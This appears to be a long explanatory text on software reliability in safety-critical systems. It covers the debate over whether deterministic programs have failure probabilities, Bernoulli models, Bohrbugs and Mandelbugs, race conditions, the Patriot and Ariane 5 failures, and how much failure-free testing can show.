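Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, restated the argument in words first used thirty years earlier. It has four steps:

1. A program fails on a fixed set of inputs. Until somebody changes the program, it will fail on each of them every time.
2. Nobody can say for certain which inputs will arrive in future, or when one of the failing inputs will.
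3. The times at which the program fails are therefore uncertain, so its failures form a random (or "stochastic") process.
4. Engineers can describe that process with the measures they already use for hardware, such as the PFD. The program therefore has a reliability.

The first step, that software is deterministic, is also the opponents' main point. It holds only if "input" includes everything in the environment and in the computer's memory that affects the result, as it does in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency. Some bugs seem not to repeat, often because nobody recorded part of the input. The second step depends on the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in actual use.

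Suppose that the program in the pressure shutdown can face 10,000 kinds of demand, which differ in how fast the pressure rises, how warm the vessel is and so on. It handles 9,997 of them correctly. It fails on the other three, all very fast rises in a cold vessel, because it mistakes them for sensor noise. If all 10,000 kinds are equally likely,

PFD = 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003

The company then installs the same program on two more vessels, where the mix of demands is different:

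| Vessel | Probability of each failing kind | PFD of the program | Average number of demands per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 3,333 |
| Second, often started cold | 0.002 | 0.006 | 167 |
| Third, always warm | 0 | 0 | No failures |

On the second vessel, the unchanged program alone has a PFD of 0.006, three times the 0.002 that the designer allowed for the whole shutdown. A PFD for software is therefore meaningless without an operational profile, and tests with the wrong profile give the wrong PFD.

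Computer scientists now include this dependence in their definitions of reliability. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), the "operational reliability" of a deterministic program P is the probability that its output P(x) has a required property when the input x comes from a stated distribution. If the program uses random numbers, the seed used to generate them counts as another input. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to two users of one AI model, who can face different failure probabilities because they use it differently.

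Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, objected on the same mailing list that the environment is random, not the software. Littlewood answered that software fails at random if it meets its faults at random. Tudor agreed that the environment is almost certainly random but still insisted that the software is not, and that it therefore has no reliability. Tudor is right that all the randomness in the example comes from the vessel. But a valve's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as the fluid that flows through it, and engineers still give the valve a failure rate, though they have to state the conditions. Tudor also complained that software statistics in standards cost industry and taxpayers money. That may be true, but it is an objection to how people use the numbers and doesn't affect the argument's four steps.

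### Deterministic does not mean predictable

The opposing view came up again when IEC's experts were revising Annex D of Part 7, which describes how to evaluate existing software statistically. An Australian assessor commented that software execution is deterministic and therefore not stochastic, as Ladkin recounts in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, an August 2024 mailing-list discussion.

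Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, reply that this confuses determinism with predictability. A program is deterministic if its starting state and inputs fix everything it does afterwards. It is predictable only if somebody can work out the result in advance. A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic because it always returns the same number for the same prompt, and testers rely on this to reproduce a run. But with a good generator, the only practical way to find the number is to run the program.

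Their second example is a program that feeds a number through a simple formula over and over, then outputs 1 if the result is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A well-known formula of this kind is the logistic map, x ← λx(1 − x). With λ = 4, the gap between two nearby starting values roughly doubles at each step. Two values that differ by one part in a billion give unrelated results after about thirty steps, although ordinary arithmetic fixes every step. (Ladkin and colleagues print a different formula, λ(1 − x²) − 1, which is chaotic only for λ between about 1.8 and 2. The larger values of λ that they discuss roughly fit the logistic map.)

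The generator and the chaotic formula show that a deterministic program can be unpredictable, but they are poor models of safety software. A trip program that compares a reading with a limit is not chaotic, and an engineer who knew the next input could easily predict its output. Ladkin and colleagues' example of a die is a better model. If a robot hand throws a die in a closed room, someone who records its height, speed and spin at release could in principle calculate which face will land up. For anyone who knows only the range of those quantities, the result is a matter of chance. Similarly, the trip program responds correctly to some possible pressure rises and incorrectly to others, and the share of incorrect outputs is the PFD.

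### The Bernoulli process

Littlewood's four steps establish that failures form a random process, but not which one. The simplest candidate for a function that works on demand is a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, state its two assumptions:

- The outcomes of successive demands are statistically independent.
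- The probability of failure, p, is the same for every demand.

If both hold, the probability that the first failure comes on demand number k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. For the program on the first vessel, with p = 0.0003, the average wait is 1/p, or 3,333 demands. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands is 1 − 0.9997^1000, or about 26%. For a function in continuous mode, the model is a Poisson process, which uses a constant rate per hour instead of a constant probability per demand.

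In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin compares a program to an urn of black and white balls. Each demand draws a ball, and a black one means failure. For the first vessel, the urn would hold 9,997 white balls and three black ones. The second vessel's urn would also hold extra copies of the three black balls. The program is deterministic, so no ball ever changes colour, but the draw is still random. The draws are a Bernoulli process only if somebody puts each ball back and stirs the urn before the next draw.

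*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* stresses that a program's p stays constant over the product's life, whereas IEC's average PFD is designed mainly for hardware that people test and repair. The feed valve's chance of being stuck rises between yearly tests, but the program's p remains 0.0003 all year, and proof-testing the valve does not reduce it.

### The 2022 exchange

Daniels and Tudor criticized the Bernoulli model in the first issue of the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* in January 2022. They called it "fundamentally flawed" because the probability of success is not the same every time a program runs. Littlewood and Strigini replied in the same journal, as did Ladkin in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022).

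Littlewood and Strigini complain that Daniels and Tudor mix up three questions: whether people misuse a model, whether the model is valid for a given system, and whether there is enough evidence to support the claim. The two sides largely agree about evidence, since neither thinks testing could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service. They disagree mainly about misuse and validity. Some of Daniels and Tudor's examples are much better than others.

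One example is a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works correctly 65,535 times. On the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong, even though an assessor who had counted the successes would be most confident at that point. Ladkin replies that these runs were not Bernoulli trials, because each one started with whatever the previous one left in memory. A proper trial has a known starting state, an input and an outcome. If the controller clears its memory after every demand, the counter never gets beyond 1 and the fault does no harm. For programs that have to run without a reset, Littlewood and Strigini had suggested in 1997 that testers treat a whole mission as one trial. A program that runs once a minute reaches run 65,536 after about 45 days, so a single year-long trial would expose the fault.

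The replies are right about the mathematics, but they depend on the assessor knowing whether anything survives a reset. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux operating system deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at startup to use as a source of random numbers. The counter is therefore a valid concern for anyone who knows only how many times a program has run successfully.

Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours before failing the next day. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because anyone assessing a program that depends on the date must sample all the dates on which people will use it. This answer works for tests, in which an engineer can set the clock forward, but not for service records, which never include future dates.

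The assessor may also not realise that the program uses the date, and Ladkin accepts that such hidden inputs are a practical problem. Ladkin recounts an experiment in the North Sea in which a team jammed the GPS signal near a ship and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told the team that the radar did not use GPS, but one of its small components relied on GPS for timing. Statistics cannot correct for an input that nobody has identified, so Daniels and Tudor are right that it is easy to be overconfident.

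Their point about clustered defects is weaker. They argue that ten defects in ten components will most likely all be in two of the components, so an engineer who finds one should expect more nearby. Ladkin does not see what this has to do with the Bernoulli model, and it is irrelevant for a program that nobody changes. The trip program's PFD is 0.0003 whether its three failing demands come from one defective component or three.

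Daniels and Tudor could have made a stronger case by considering how the inputs that cause failures cluster. In 1997 Littlewood and Strigini explained that these inputs may lie close together, and that a control program's inputs change only gradually from one sensor reading to the next. If such a program fails on one reading, it is likely to fail on the next, which violates the assumption that failures are independent.

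Some software has hidden modes. Microsoft's Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that opened after a certain series of keystrokes, and much industrial software has a debug mode for maintainers. Daniels and Tudor warn that such a program could work for years until the trigger occurs. Ladkin answers that a trigger that occurs by chance is just another input that causes failure, so its probability is part of p.

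This is correct if the operational profile includes the trigger, but Ladkin and Littlewood had themselves described a case in which it does not. In that case, the maintainer's records leave out debug sessions, and the new plant occasionally happens to send the exact combination that starts one. They conclude that the old and new input distributions must be identical, not just similar, which would be very hard to show for most software. A malicious trigger is worse, because an attacker chooses the moment and past frequencies do not predict it.

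Daniels and Tudor also compare running one copy of a program for a million hours with running a million copies for an hour each. They think the second test gives no confidence that the program will run for even two hours. Ladkin considers the two tests equivalent and says that Daniels and Tudor give no argument against this, but their example of the counter is such an argument. At one run a minute, each copy would stop after sixty runs, so none of the million copies would reach the fault. The tests are equivalent only if the program starts afresh for each demand.

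Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on mathematical proof and on the development rules of DO-178C, which they defend by citing aviation's nearly 30 years of good experience. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this defence is also a statistical argument, though an informal one. It assumes that the next aircraft's software will resemble earlier software, much as the Bernoulli model assumes that the next demand will resemble earlier ones.

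Both sides have reasonable practical worries. Daniels and Tudor fear that companies will use service records to get software into aircraft even though it was not developed to any safety standard. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software failures in decades. The sensors' software is older than the current IEC 61508, so to use it in a new safety application the company would nominally have to rewrite it, replacing a proven program with an unproven one.

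### Which systems fit the model

Even Daniels and Tudor allow that the Bernoulli model may suit a software interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action) if it uses only logical rules and has no memory. Littlewood and Strigini extend this to reactor protection systems, which may go a year between demands. They see good arguments that p stays roughly constant for some time.

The model can also apply to programs with some memory. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast, so it must store recent readings. They treat the whole sequence of readings as a single input. If nothing from one sequence is left in memory when the next begins, the program is "effectively stateless" and the model applies.

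The pressure shutdown also seems to fit, since the pressure should pass 10 bar only about once in ten years and the controller can clear its memory in between. But the assessor also has to check that the causes of the demands vary, because rare demands are not necessarily independent. If a worn regulator caused the same fast pressure rise every winter, a program that failed on it one winter would fail again the next.

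Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can make a test record look far better than it is. Suppose a program fails on average once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, it has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If they come in runs of ten, the chance is about 74%, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic. In their method, assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation and get a more cautious limit on the PFD. This supports Daniels and Tudor's criticism of careless modelling, but it also lets assessors deal with the problem without giving up statistics.

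The model fits worst for large programs that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has run for 10⁸ hours without failing. The only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the operating system receives during that run, including when each input arrives. The same sequence will hardly ever occur twice, so the record covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Littlewood conceded in 2015 that some processes are too complex for the simple Bernoulli and Poisson models.

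### What the probability describes

Littlewood and Ladkin agree that software failures can have probabilities but describe those probabilities differently. Littlewood calls the uncertainty about failures "aleatory", meaning that chance is part of the failure process and engineers can reduce the uncertainty but never eliminate it. Ladkin regards a probability as something people impose on a situation, "an interpretation, not an inherence", and cites the statistician David Spiegelhalter's view that probability does not really exist, except possibly at the subatomic level.

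Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, identifies two sources of uncertainty: which inputs make the program fail, and which inputs will arrive. In the vessel example, the first is simply ignorance, because the three failing demands are already fixed and an engineer who analysed the code well enough could list them. The second depends on the vessel. Fast rises in the cold make up a certain share of its demands, whether or not anyone has estimated that share.

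"This program fails on 0.03% of demands on this vessel" is a claim about how the program performs on the vessel. "We are 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1%" depends on what the assessor has observed, so more tests could change that confidence even if the program and the vessel stayed the same.

Hardware failures are no more random than software failures in that someone with enough knowledge might predict either. Someone who knew every detail of the gas supply, the pipework and the weather might be able to predict the next fast pressure rise, and to them the program's failure would not be random. A person with equally detailed knowledge of the sensor's diaphragm could predict when it will corrode through, yet IEC calls that failure random.

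### Systematic cause, random moment

A software failure can be both systematic and random. As Littlewood and Strigini put it in 1997, "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not the series of failures that users see. The trip program's failure is systematic because the same fast rise in a cold vessel will cause it every time until a programmer corrects the code. It is also random in the ordinary sense, because nobody knows when the next such rise will come.

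IEC's definitions reserve "random" for hardware that degrades, which obscures the fact that systematic failures can also have a probability. Engineers can still correctly infer from the label "systematic" that adding an identical controller will not help.

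## Software faults that do not reappear when the input is repeated

Littlewood's argument starts with a program that always fails on certain inputs. In practice, a user may report a crash that does not recur when the programmer enters the same data. Ladkin and colleagues accept that even a deterministic program may give different results for the same input on a real processor. Heat or humidity may cause an intermittent hardware fault, or another computer in the network may affect the result. Even on sound hardware, the result can depend on timing, which people rarely record as part of the input.

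### How two threads lose an update

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. Suppose the vessel's controller has two pressure sensors, each with its own thread, and needs both to agree so that one bad sensor cannot cause a spurious trip. When a sensor first reads above 10 bar, its thread adds 1 to a shared count. The controller shuts the feed valve when the count reaches 2.

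To add 1, a thread reads the count from memory, does the addition and writes the result back. If thread A finishes before thread B starts, the count goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and the valve shuts. But the steps can also overlap:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Count in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Adds 1 and gets 1 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Adds 1 and gets 1 | 0 |
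| 5 | Writes 1 | | 1 |
| 6 | | Writes 1 | 1 |

Thread B reads the count before thread A writes its result, so A's update is lost. Both sensors have reported high pressure, but the count is 1 and the valve stays open. Programmers call this a race condition. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes each thread wait until the other has finished its update.

The failure is rare because the overlap is so short. Suppose that an update takes 10 nanoseconds and that B starts at any moment from half a millisecond before A to half a millisecond after, all equally likely. An update is lost only if the two start within 10 nanoseconds of each other:

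chance of failure per demand = 20 nanoseconds ÷ 1,000,000 nanoseconds = 1 in 50,000

An engineer who repeats the same pressure rise 10,000 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the failure. The failure rate can also change without any change to the program. On a new processor that always started the two threads within 50 nanoseconds of each other, the shutdown would fail on one demand in five.

### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

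Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, divided software faults into two kinds in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes another failure whenever the program retries the operation, as the mistyped limit of 100 bar does. A Heisenbug usually causes no failure on the retry. Gray conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are Heisenbugs, because testers have already found and removed those that cause a failure every time.

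The name "Heisenbug" refers to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Some engineers use it more narrowly, for a problem that goes away when somebody tries to see what is wrong, for instance by turning on tracing. Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs* quotes this definition from the database researcher Bruce Lindsay, who was present when the term was coined.

Programmers often investigate a fault by adding instructions that print the program's data, but this can change how often a lost update occurs. Such printing takes several milliseconds of processor time, according to Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021) in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*. If thread A prints a message before it reads the count, its update starts too late to overlap with the other thread's, and the failure disappears. If both threads print between reading and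 writing, their updates overlap for so long that nearly every run fails. Trace circuits on the chip can record a program's execution without slowing it down, but they produce so much data that a recording typically covers only a few seconds.

Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi later revised the terms. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System*, use their definitions:

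- A Bohrbug causes a failure consistently under a well-defined set of conditions.
- A Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, is hard to reproduce because the conditions that trigger it, or the path from the first error to the failure, are complex.
- An aging-related bug is a Mandelbug that makes failures more frequent, or performance worse, the longer the program runs.

In this scheme, Lindsay's Heisenbugs are another subtype of Mandelbug. Gray's Heisenbugs correspond roughly to Mandelbugs as a whole, but the match is poor because Gray's definition depends on whether a retry works and the later one on how complex the trigger is. Xiao and colleagues' examples include a Linux machine that resumed normally after its first suspension but not after its second. They class the fault as a Mandelbug because of the delay between cause and failure, although it might well appear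 every time the machine is suspended twice.

Weiss and colleagues allow the conditions for a Bohrbug to be "possibly not yet understood". Taken literally, this could also make the lost update a Bohrbug, since it happens whenever the two threads start within 10 nanoseconds of each other. The classification therefore depends on which conditions an engineer can observe and control. Chillarege also complains in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers* (2011) that the definitions cause confusion.

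### How common are they?

Gray tested the conjecture on the error logs of several dozen Tandem systems, looking at faults in the spooler, the program that queues print jobs. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped, and a second process retried the operation. The retry failed for only one of 132 software faults, so Gray counted the other 131 as Heisenbugs.

Later researchers classified bug reports instead and found far more Bohrbugs. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) examined faults in the on-board software of 18 missions run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Xiao and colleagues read 5,741 reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that 4,378 described real bugs; they also collected figures for other programs.

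| Software | What the researchers counted | Bohrbugs | Mandelbugs | Aging-related bugs (included in Mandelbugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem spooler | 132 logged faults | 0.8% | 99.2% (Heisenbugs in Gray's sense) | Not given |
| JPL space missions | 520 faults | 61.4% | 36.5% | 4.4% |
| Linux kernel | 4,378 bugs | 55.8% | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| MySQL database | Bug reports | 56.6% | 38% | Not given |
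| Android | Bug reports | 65.2% | 31.4% | Not given |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because some faults could not be classified. Xiao and colleagues also cite Bohrbug shares of 81.1% for the web server HTTPD and 92.5% for AXIS, a web-services program. Chillarege used a different method, based on the circumstances that exposed each defect, and estimated that 20% to 40% of the bugs in a commercial product were Mandelbugs.

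Gray's result differs so much partly because the log recorded failures in service, and one bug can cause many failures. Suppose a program has six Bohrbugs that each cause one failure a year and four Mandelbugs that each cause a hundred. Mandelbugs are then 40% of the bugs but cause 99% of the failures. The spooler log also covered only faults the program detected. A wrong result that passed the program's checks would not have triggered a retry.

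The bug reports have the opposite bias, because Xiao and colleagues used only reports that programmers had closed with a change to the code, and a bug that nobody can reproduce is less likely to be closed that way. However, not every Mandelbug behaves like the lost update. In Linux, timing bugs made up about 37% of the Mandelbugs not related to aging, or 12% of all bugs.

The evidence that Mandelbugs become more prominent as software matures is mixed. Their share of bugs rose over the life of Linux version 2.6.27, which developers maintained for an unusually long time. Across all versions, the share of Mandelbugs unrelated to aging slowly fell, probably because new features kept introducing Bohrbugs. In Chillarege's commercial product, the Mandelbug share seemed to fall as the product aged.

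None of these counts comes from industrial protection systems, so the designer of the pressure shutdown cannot use them to estimate what proportion of the shutdown's failures would be repeatable. The counts do show that faults of both kinds remain in carefully developed software.

### Retrying and restarting

Engineers already deal with transient hardware faults by trying again, for example by resending a message that electrical noise has corrupted. Gray proposed doing the same for software with a "process pair", in which one process does the work and a backup waits on another processor. Each process checks its own data and stops at the first sign of an error. The backup then takes over, and the system undoes any half-finished work and restarts it from the original request. The fault is still in the program, but the timing has changed, so the second attempt usually succeeds.

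Retrying does not help with a Bohrbug, which causes the same failure whenever the same input is repeated. If the software's pressure limit is wrongly set to 100 bar, a backup running the same software will also leave the valve open. A retry may also fail with a Mandelbug, which depends on more than the input, if the condition that triggers it persists, such as a full disk.

Gray found some further support in IBM's MVS operating system, where about 90% of software faults had recovery routines, which worked 76% of the time. Gray concluded that these routines made software failures four times rarer. But if faults without a routine always stopped the system, the routines would have prevented only 68% of failures (90% of 76%), making failures about three times rarer.

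Process pairs also show that identical copies of a program can give some protection against its faults, because copies that share every fault need not fail together. If either of two controllers can shut the valve and each loses an update once in 50,000 demands, both will fail together about once in 2.5 billion demands, provided their timing is unrelated. Gray warns that this does not work for processors in lockstep, which execute the same instructions at the same time and so fail in the same way. Two controllers that take their timing from the same sensor signals may have a similar problem, so a designer cannot assume that they fail independently.

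*Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) reports that companies successfully use retries, reboots and switches to an identical copy, and gives a cluster of IBM application servers and Avaya's gateway servers as examples. These methods have a much worse record in aerospace. In the NASA study *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace, and judged that a reboot would have cleared only four. In 47 of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, and a reboot would have helped in only one of those. Reboots can also cause harm. In 2019, computer restarts shut down the engine of the Beresheet lander during its descent to the Moon.

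Prokop's list probably understates the value of restarting, because a failure that a quick restart cured would rarely become a notable incident. But it does point to a serious limitation of restarting in safety systems, since something has to detect the failure before the system can retry. In the pressure shutdown, a count of 1 looks exactly like a high reading from one sensor, so nothing prompts a retry. A better design would reset the count and compare both readings with the limit again every tenth of a second. A lost update would then normally delay the shutdown by only a tenth of a second.

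### The Patriot's clock

Software does not wear out, but a running program can deteriorate as the contents of memory change, even though its instructions stay the same. In Linux, over two-thirds of the aging-related bugs involved memory. These were typically leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and eventually none is left.

In the best-known aging-related failure, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces the failure to the way the computer handled time.

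The Patriot's radar detected a missile, predicted where it would be next and then looked only in that part of the sky. For the prediction, the computer took the time since it was last switched on, stored as a whole number of tenths of a second, and converted it to a real number with 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth counted. The loss grew in proportion to the running time:

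| Hours since start | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had been running for about 20 hours, an incoming missile would be outside the area its radar was searching. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The system's designers had expected a Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, so the fault mattered little until the Army changed how it used the system.

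American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February sent the Army data showing the shift after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

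Rebooting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Engineers call a scheduled restart like this rejuvenation, and it resembles replacing a valve before it wears out. It makes sense only if failures become more likely with running time. A 90-second reboot every eight hours would have left the battery unable to respond for about 0.3% of the time. That is much better than a radar searching the wrong place, but the same proportion of downtime would exceed the pressure shutdown's PFD target of 0.002 unless a second controller kept working during the restart.

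### Are these failures random?

The Patriot failure was predictable to anyone who knew about the fault and how long the battery had been running. To predict the lost update, someone would need to know the full state of the processor and the exact arrival time of every signal, which together determine whether the two threads overlap. Nobody observes that state, and ordinary tests do not control it, so for engineers the failure is a matter of chance. Littlewood's argument about uncertain inputs still applies if "input" includes the timing. The probability of 1 in 50,000 is then part of the program's PFD, and a test that sends both sensor signals at exactly the same moment would give the wrong figure.

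In his book on safety-critical software, Chris Hobbs, a software safety specialist at BlackBerry QNX, calls IEC 61508's assumption that all software failures are systematic "extremely naive" (quoted in the blog post *Software Heresy*). He attributes the assumption to a time when programs had a single thread and ran on a single-core processor.

Hobbs is right that repeating the input no longer guarantees the same failure, but IEC's definition of a systematic failure also depends on the remedy. A restart may get the controller working again, but only a change to the program, such as adding a lock, eliminates the lost update, so the failure still fits that part of the definition. The requirement of a deterministic link to a cause fits less well, because the missing lock makes the failure possible without determining when it happens. IEC also notes that an engineer can induce a systematic failure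 by simulating its cause, which here means controlling when two threads start to within 10 nanoseconds.

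## What failure-free testing and service history can show

The Bernoulli model lets assessors put a limit on a program's PFD without knowing which inputs make it fail. Suppose they test the pressure shutdown's program on n independent demands, drawn to match those it will meet on the vessel, and it handles all of them correctly. If its PFD is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the PFD is below p, they make n large enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

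(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence the assessors need 4.6/p demands, since ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

Given the PFDs of the vessel's sensor, controller hardware and valves, the software can have a PFD of at most 0.0007. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, the assessors need about 4,300 demands without a failure, and for 99% confidence they need 6,600. At one real demand every ten years, 4,300 demands would take 43,000 years. But engineers can simulate pressure rises, and if each simulation lasts five minutes, 4,300 of them take 15 days.

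"95% confidence", which is easily misread, means that a program with a PFD of p or worse had at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a program that passed is good enough also depends on how good the programs submitted for testing generally are. If a company submits 100 programs, of which 90 fail on average once in 1,000 demands and ten never fail, then after 3,000 tests each, all ten good programs and on average four or five of the bad ones will have no failures. Nearly a third of the programs that pass will therefore be bad.

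### Two tables for the same SIL

IEC (2000) applies this rule to existing software in Annex D of Part 7, which covers both tests and operating experience. Ladkin and Littlewood use the same formula but get numbers a tenth as large. The following table compares the two sets of numbers at 95% confidence, with hours of continuous operation converted to years.

| SIL | Demands, Ladkin and Littlewood | Demands, Annex D | Years, Ladkin and Littlewood | Years, Annex D |
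|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 34 | 340 |
| 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 340 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 34,000 | 340,000 |

The difference comes from the width of the bands. SIL 3 covers PFDs from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and a function qualifies if its PFD is below 10⁻³. Ladkin and Littlewood put that upper limit into the formula. IEC uses the lower limit, 10⁻⁴, so a program that passed IEC's test for SIL 3 would have enough evidence for SIL 4 by Ladkin and Littlewood's table.

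IEC gives no reason for its choice, but a good one is that the band applies to the whole safety function. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the software alone could still account for all of the failure probability that SIL 3 allows. After 30,000, the assessors can be confident that it accounts for no more than a tenth, which leaves the rest for the sensor and valves.

Several copies of a program can accumulate the required operating hours together. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's table, 340 controllers running for a year without failure would be enough for SIL 2 in continuous mode, and that is a realistic number for a successful product. SIL 4 would take 34,000 controllers.

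### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹ per hour

For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the rule gives three billion hours of failure-free testing, or 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the 1993 journal version of their argument, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

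Redundant versions of the program do not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If they failed independently, two would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would most likely reveal none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. To rule this out, they would have to measure the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same level of reliability.

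The obstacle is the number of inputs per hour. A flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, and a test has to run all of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take only 16 days. They treat this as a curiosity, because real-time systems are rarely so slow. But the pressure shutdown receives inputs even less often, which is why its 4,300 tests are feasible.

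Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by asking what an assessor should expect after a clean record. Their assessor knows that the program has a constant failure rate λ and starts out regarding every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is then the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

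∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another million hours without failing is only about one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that no assessor knows quite so little, so they also consider one with a favourable opinion of the program. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give the program a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure for a test of only 1,000 hours to raise that chance to 50%.

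They do not conclude that the 10⁻⁹ target is unreasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Engineers might even achieve the target, but they could not know this until the aircraft had flown for a very long time.

### When a clean record carries over

These numbers hold only if the record applies to the intended use. For operating experience, IEC requires an identical version of the software, an effective system for reporting failures and a "similar" operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical profile, because a program's records may leave out its debug or maintenance mode. Suppose such a program has handled 30,000 demands correctly, which suggests a PFD below 0.0001. If a new plant sends the maintenance input once in 500 demands and the program fails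 each time, the PFD there is at least 0.002, which is 20 times that bound.

"Identical" is stricter than the mathematics requires. If no demand becomes more than twice as likely at the new plant, the demands on which the program fails can at most double in frequency, so its PFD can at most double. The assessors can allow for that by collecting twice as many clean demands. The maintenance input is dangerous because its probability rises from zero, so no number of clean demands would be enough.

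Assessors may not know all of a system's inputs. For example, a ship's radar stopped working when a team jammed GPS. Years of service with a good GPS signal would not have revealed that the radar depended on it.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, is the best-known case of a service record that did not carry over to a new system. Engineers had reused navigation software that worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so a value in the program became too large for the 16-bit number meant to hold it. The main and backup navigation units ran the same software and both shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as proof that a small change of operational profile can be catastrophic. The change was small for the rocket as a whole, but it meant that every normal Ariane 5 flight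 would reach a horizontal speed that Ariane 4 never did.

Missed failures weaken a record too. If operators notice and report only half the failures, 3,000 demands with no reported failure show only that noticed failures occur on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and the true PFD could be twice that. Failures are especially easy to miss in a redundant system, because when one controller shuts the valve in time, nobody may realise that the other did nothing.

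If the program is not changed, 4,750 demands with one failure statistically support the same limit as 3,000 with none. But developers are unlikely to leave a known dangerous fault in place, and the corrected program is a new version. Daniels and Tudor hold that the count must then restart at zero unless somebody can justify keeping the old data. A product updated every few months may therefore never build up a long enough record.

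### Starting from the chance that a program has no faults

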